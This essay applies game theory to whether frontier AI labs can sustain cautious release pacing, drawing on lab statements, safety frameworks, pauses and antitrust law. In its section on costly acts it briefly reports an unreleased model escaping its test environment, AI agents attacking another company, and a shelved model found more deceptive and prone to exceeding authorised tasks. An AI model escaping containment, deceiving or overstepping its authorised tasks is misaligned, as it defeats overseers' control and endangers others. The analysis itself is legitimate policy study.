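The 1982 theorem takes the rival's prior as given. A real rival would have to estimate the chance that the lab is a reciprocator from what it knows about the lab. It can learn little from careful releases early in the series, because an opportunist would be careful then too. It needs to find things that a reciprocator would say or do and an opportunist probably wouldn't.

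### What the labs have said

Public statements mostly fail that test. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic took a similar position in writing in June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

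An opportunist would also be willing to make this offer, since any lab gains if it persuades a rival to hold back. Suppose a reciprocator would certainly make the offer and an opportunist would make it with probability 90%. Hearing the offer should then raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the lab is a reciprocator from 5% to only 5.5%.

Anthropic's offer also differs from tit-for-tat, which begins with a careful release. If two labs will each slow down only after seeing the other do so, both will wait unless they arrange to start together. Felstead recalls the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

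Amodei has since written, in his November essay, that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He still wants the industry to slow down. A rival could reasonably expect Anthropic to slow down along with others, but not to halt.

The endorsements of 12 September were shorter and contained no commitments. Elon Musk, for example, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. That would give an opportunist good reason to join in. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture.

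The companies' responses to Amodei's plan are more informative. The plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI began a narrower version two months later.

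Coordination on pace has not gone beyond proposals. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit than OpenAI's models.

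Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). He noted that each lab measures itself on its own code, and warned that capping this first stage of training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score about the same on Kaplan's version of the measure, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

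OpenAI copied Anthropic's evaluators, and Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure within two weeks, which looks a little like reciprocity. But a lab gives up much less by taking these steps than by holding back a finished model, and an opportunistic lab might copy them to impress recruits or regulators.

### What the safety frameworks promise

A rival can learn more from the companies' written safety policies, because they describe what each company plans to do in particular circumstances. All three policies below take some account of competitors.

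OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

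On paper, OpenAI starts careful and may respond to a careless rival, as a reciprocator does, but the response is optional and limited. With the running payoffs, a rival gains by cutting corners if it thinks the chance of full retaliation is below one in three. The weaker the response, the more likely it must be to deter the rival. OpenAI's conditions make sense as protection for the public, but they also make the clause a weaker deterrent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework, so the clause may not last.

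Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This commitment didn't depend on other developers, so it matched the principled lab of the earlier section, which is careful whatever its rival does. Anthropic gave up that position in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now lists measures it expects to take regardless of others, and makes its most demanding commitments conditional on what competitors do.

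These conditional commitments concern "highly capable" models. A model reaches that level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution to research appears to have doubled the pace of progress. There are three cases:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
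- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, again delaying as needed.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

The second commitment is the closest any of the three companies comes to the cooperative half of tit-for-tat. Anthropic doesn't commit to the retaliatory half, which would mean cutting corners if a rival does. If a rival did, Anthropic could argue that its own models add little to the risk others already impose, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on that argument. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. A rival that rushed a release therefore couldn't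 tell whether Anthropic would rush the next one.

Giving up the unconditional promise might make the rival more careful if the rival believed that Anthropic would retaliate. In a 100-release game, even a 2% chance that the lab was principled made it worthwhile to test a lab that appeared to reciprocate. But the change also showed that Anthropic can withdraw a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the collective action problem as the company's main justification. That problem is real, but it already existed when Anthropic made the original promise.

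Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) allows the company to consider other public models' capabilities and safeguards when it decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more adds little danger. It may also accept weaker security for a model if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. One company's carelessness can therefore lower Google's standard, but Google isn't trying to punish anyone, and the careless company might not be a close rival.

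| Company | If competitors are careful | If a competitor is careless | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps its own requirements | May loosen them within limits | Principled lab with an escape clause |
| Anthropic | Matches or exceeds them for highly capable models | Makes no such commitment, but may still pause | Conditional cooperator without a clear threat |
| Google | Applies its own standard | May accept less protection, since its model adds less risk | Neither |

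None of these policies fully describes a reciprocator. They also leave the decisive judgments to the company, so an opportunist could adopt any of them.

### What the labs have given up

Costly acts should be more convincing, and OpenAI provides the clearest recent examples. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the pause covered the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the company had also paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

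Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

How much a rival can learn from this about OpenAI's type depends on what an opportunist would have done. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and a second incident could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. An opportunist might well have shelved the model for those reasons alone. If a reciprocator would certainly have shelved it and an opportunist would have done so with probability 70%, the rival's estimate of the chance that OpenAI is a reciprocator should rise from 5% to 7%. In the running example, an estimate of about 11%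 keeps both labs careful through most of a ten-release game. To reach that level, the rival must think that an opportunist had at most a 42% chance of shelving the model.

The pauses may also have less flattering explanations. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Pausing a large training run frees capacity, although nobody has shown that this was the motive.

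The larger difficulty is that OpenAI was responding to problems with its own models. A principled lab would have done the same, so the delay doesn't help a rival tell a principled lab from a reciprocator. Useful evidence would be a release that a lab delayed because its rival had been careful, or hurried because its rival had not. OpenAI and Anthropic have not publicly explained any of these delays that way. According to Siddiqui, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but OpenAI's own pauses went ahead without a coordinated one. A hurried release would be harder to identify, since a company that skipped a test to keep up has a strong reason not to disclose it.

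Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei claims that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics think these companies are acting in their own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. He writes that the company is ahead in the race and wants the government to require practices it has already adopted. It was also preparing to list its shares, and its chief executive was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they hinder it.

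Amodei's own case for coordination gives some support for this. He writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A company in the lead has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that preserves the current ranking.

Karpf nevertheless accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. OpenAI did delay its listing, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Anthropic has also invited outsiders to check on it, which a company planning to skip tests soon probably wouldn't do.

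If Karpf's prediction is right, Anthropic is an opportunist, but the theorem doesn't predict that an opportunist will cut corners this early. Criticism like his would endanger cooperation only if it made the company's opportunism common knowledge.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it, as did John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who said he did so partly to establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. A company's reluctance to slow down alone doesn't show that it is an opportunist, because a reciprocator won't slow down either while its rival keeps rushing.

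### What a rival could take as its prior

No one has measured the chance that either company is a reciprocator. The experiments in the previous section gave figures from about 12% to 38% for people who cooperate against their own interest, but this is only a rough comparison because those people did not answer to investors.

On the public evidence, any estimate between about 1% and 15% seems defensible for the chance that a company is the committed type. Anthropic's conditional commitments and OpenAI's shelved model support a higher estimate, while the withdrawn promise and the lack of any clear response to a rival support a lower one. In a ten-release game with the running payoffs, the number of opening releases at which both labs are certain to be careful is six if the chance is 15%, four if it is 5%, and zero if it is 1%.

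### More than two labs

Four companies endorsed a slower pace in September, and others, including Meta and several Chinese developers, also build advanced models. A lab that retaliates by cutting corners would also hurt the careful developers.

The companies' policies have the same difficulty. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of being careful at a given release, all five will be careful only 59% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors lapses and OpenAI may be able to use its clause, even if four of the five were careful.

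Having more than two labs weakens each rival's incentive to be careful. Suppose a lab retaliates whenever anyone has cut corners and, for simplicity, that the payoffs are the same as with two labs. A rival's care then matters only if all the others are careful too, and the chance of that must again be at least one third for care to be worthwhile. With four other developers, each careful 90% of the time, the chance is 66%, so the rival stays careful. If each is careful only 75% of the time, the chance falls to 32%, and the rival does better to cut corners.

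Some Chinese developers make cooperation harder to sustain by publishing their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, so neither retaliation nor a later change of mind can undo a careless release. Under Google's framework, such a release could also justify weaker safeguards on a comparable Google model. Berkowitz found no sign that developers in China were similarly reconsidering their speed. According to Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's call for a pause, the response from the public and industry fell short of the company's hopes.

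Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Each careful release therefore uses up some of that lead. If the lead were six months, and full safety work delayed each release by a month, the companies could make six careful releases before a Chinese developer caught up. After that, the companies might no longer be willing to wait for each other. If everyone knew the size of the lead, the sixth release would act much like a known final one. In practice the companies can only estimate the lead, and their estimates may differ.

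### Companies that change type

In the theorem, a reciprocator remains one until the end. But a company's conduct depends on who runs and owns it, and both can change within a few releases. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of starting as a reciprocator, and at each later release there is a 5% chance that new managers turn a reciprocator into an opportunist. By the tenth release, the chance that the lab is still a reciprocator is 12.6%, or 7.7% if the chance of change at each release is 10%. The rival is careful near the end because it expects a reciprocator to be careful at the last release, so these later figures matter more to it than the 20%. If we simply use them as the prior, the end phase stays at four releases with a 5% chance of change but grows to six with a 10% chance.

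A stock-market listing could be such a turning point, because new shareholders may object to a costly delay. Altman's explanation for postponing OpenAI's listing implies he expects some safety work to be harder in a public company. A rival might therefore trust OpenAI less once it lists, and begin cutting corners one release earlier.

Anthropic has taken steps to make its conduct depend less on individuals. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the outside reviewers for its risk reports and can also request a review. But the board doesn't need the trust's approval to change the safety policy; it only has to consult the trust first. Anthropic published five versions of that policy between February and July 2026.

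Management turnover can also help. In Step 1 of the 1982 proof, a lab that betrays its rival permanently loses its reputation. If a company replaces the managers responsible, its rival may see some chance that the new ones are reciprocators, and the two could start cooperating again.

### Antitrust law

Two labs could remove much of the doubt by telling each other exactly when they would be careful and how they would respond to a lapse. American law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead argues that a court might treat a coordinated pause this way. Even if the court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as one. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would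 endanger the public.

The risk depends on how explicit the arrangement is. A lab that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, since there is no agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor whose tests trigger the pauses are harder to defend, and a formal agreement between the labs is harder still. Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection would make a pause work, but Felstead points out that they would also prove an agreement existed.

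Tit-for-tat needs no agreement, because each lab can watch what its rival does and decide alone, and retaliating by shipping sooner is just competition. But the law discourages a lab from telling its rival "we will do the full tests as long as you do", so the lab has to hope that the rival infers this from a general policy and a few releases. The law also makes it harder for the labs to get out of a bad equilibrium by talking to each other, and their ability to do that was the best reason to expect the unbroken early cooperation in Step 8 of the proof.

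Even general statements now carry some legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to address safety, and OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. With such a law, the labs would also need much less of the trust they now lack.

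### Naming the final release

Nobody can yet say which release will be the last. The companies are still planning successors, and when OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The theorem assumes a known number of rounds, which the present race doesn't have, although the labs may foresee some events that could end it.

One is the arrival of a model that can take over AI research, since the company that has it might get too far ahead for its rivals to punish. But even Anthropic has had trouble defining this point. It revised its threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two labs are unlikely to have common knowledge of which release will meet a threshold that one of them keeps revising.

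An agreed limit on capability could be much easier to anticipate. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If the labs agreed never to go below 0.70 and had no other ongoing dealings with each other, each could work out roughly which release would be the last allowed. Two labs that knew each other to be opportunists could then reason backward from that release, and the agreement might lead them to cut corners on the releases before it. Pachocki's proposal partly avoids this because the limit would lift once developers reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. As long as both labs expected to reach that milestone, each would still have later releases at which to reward or punish the other.
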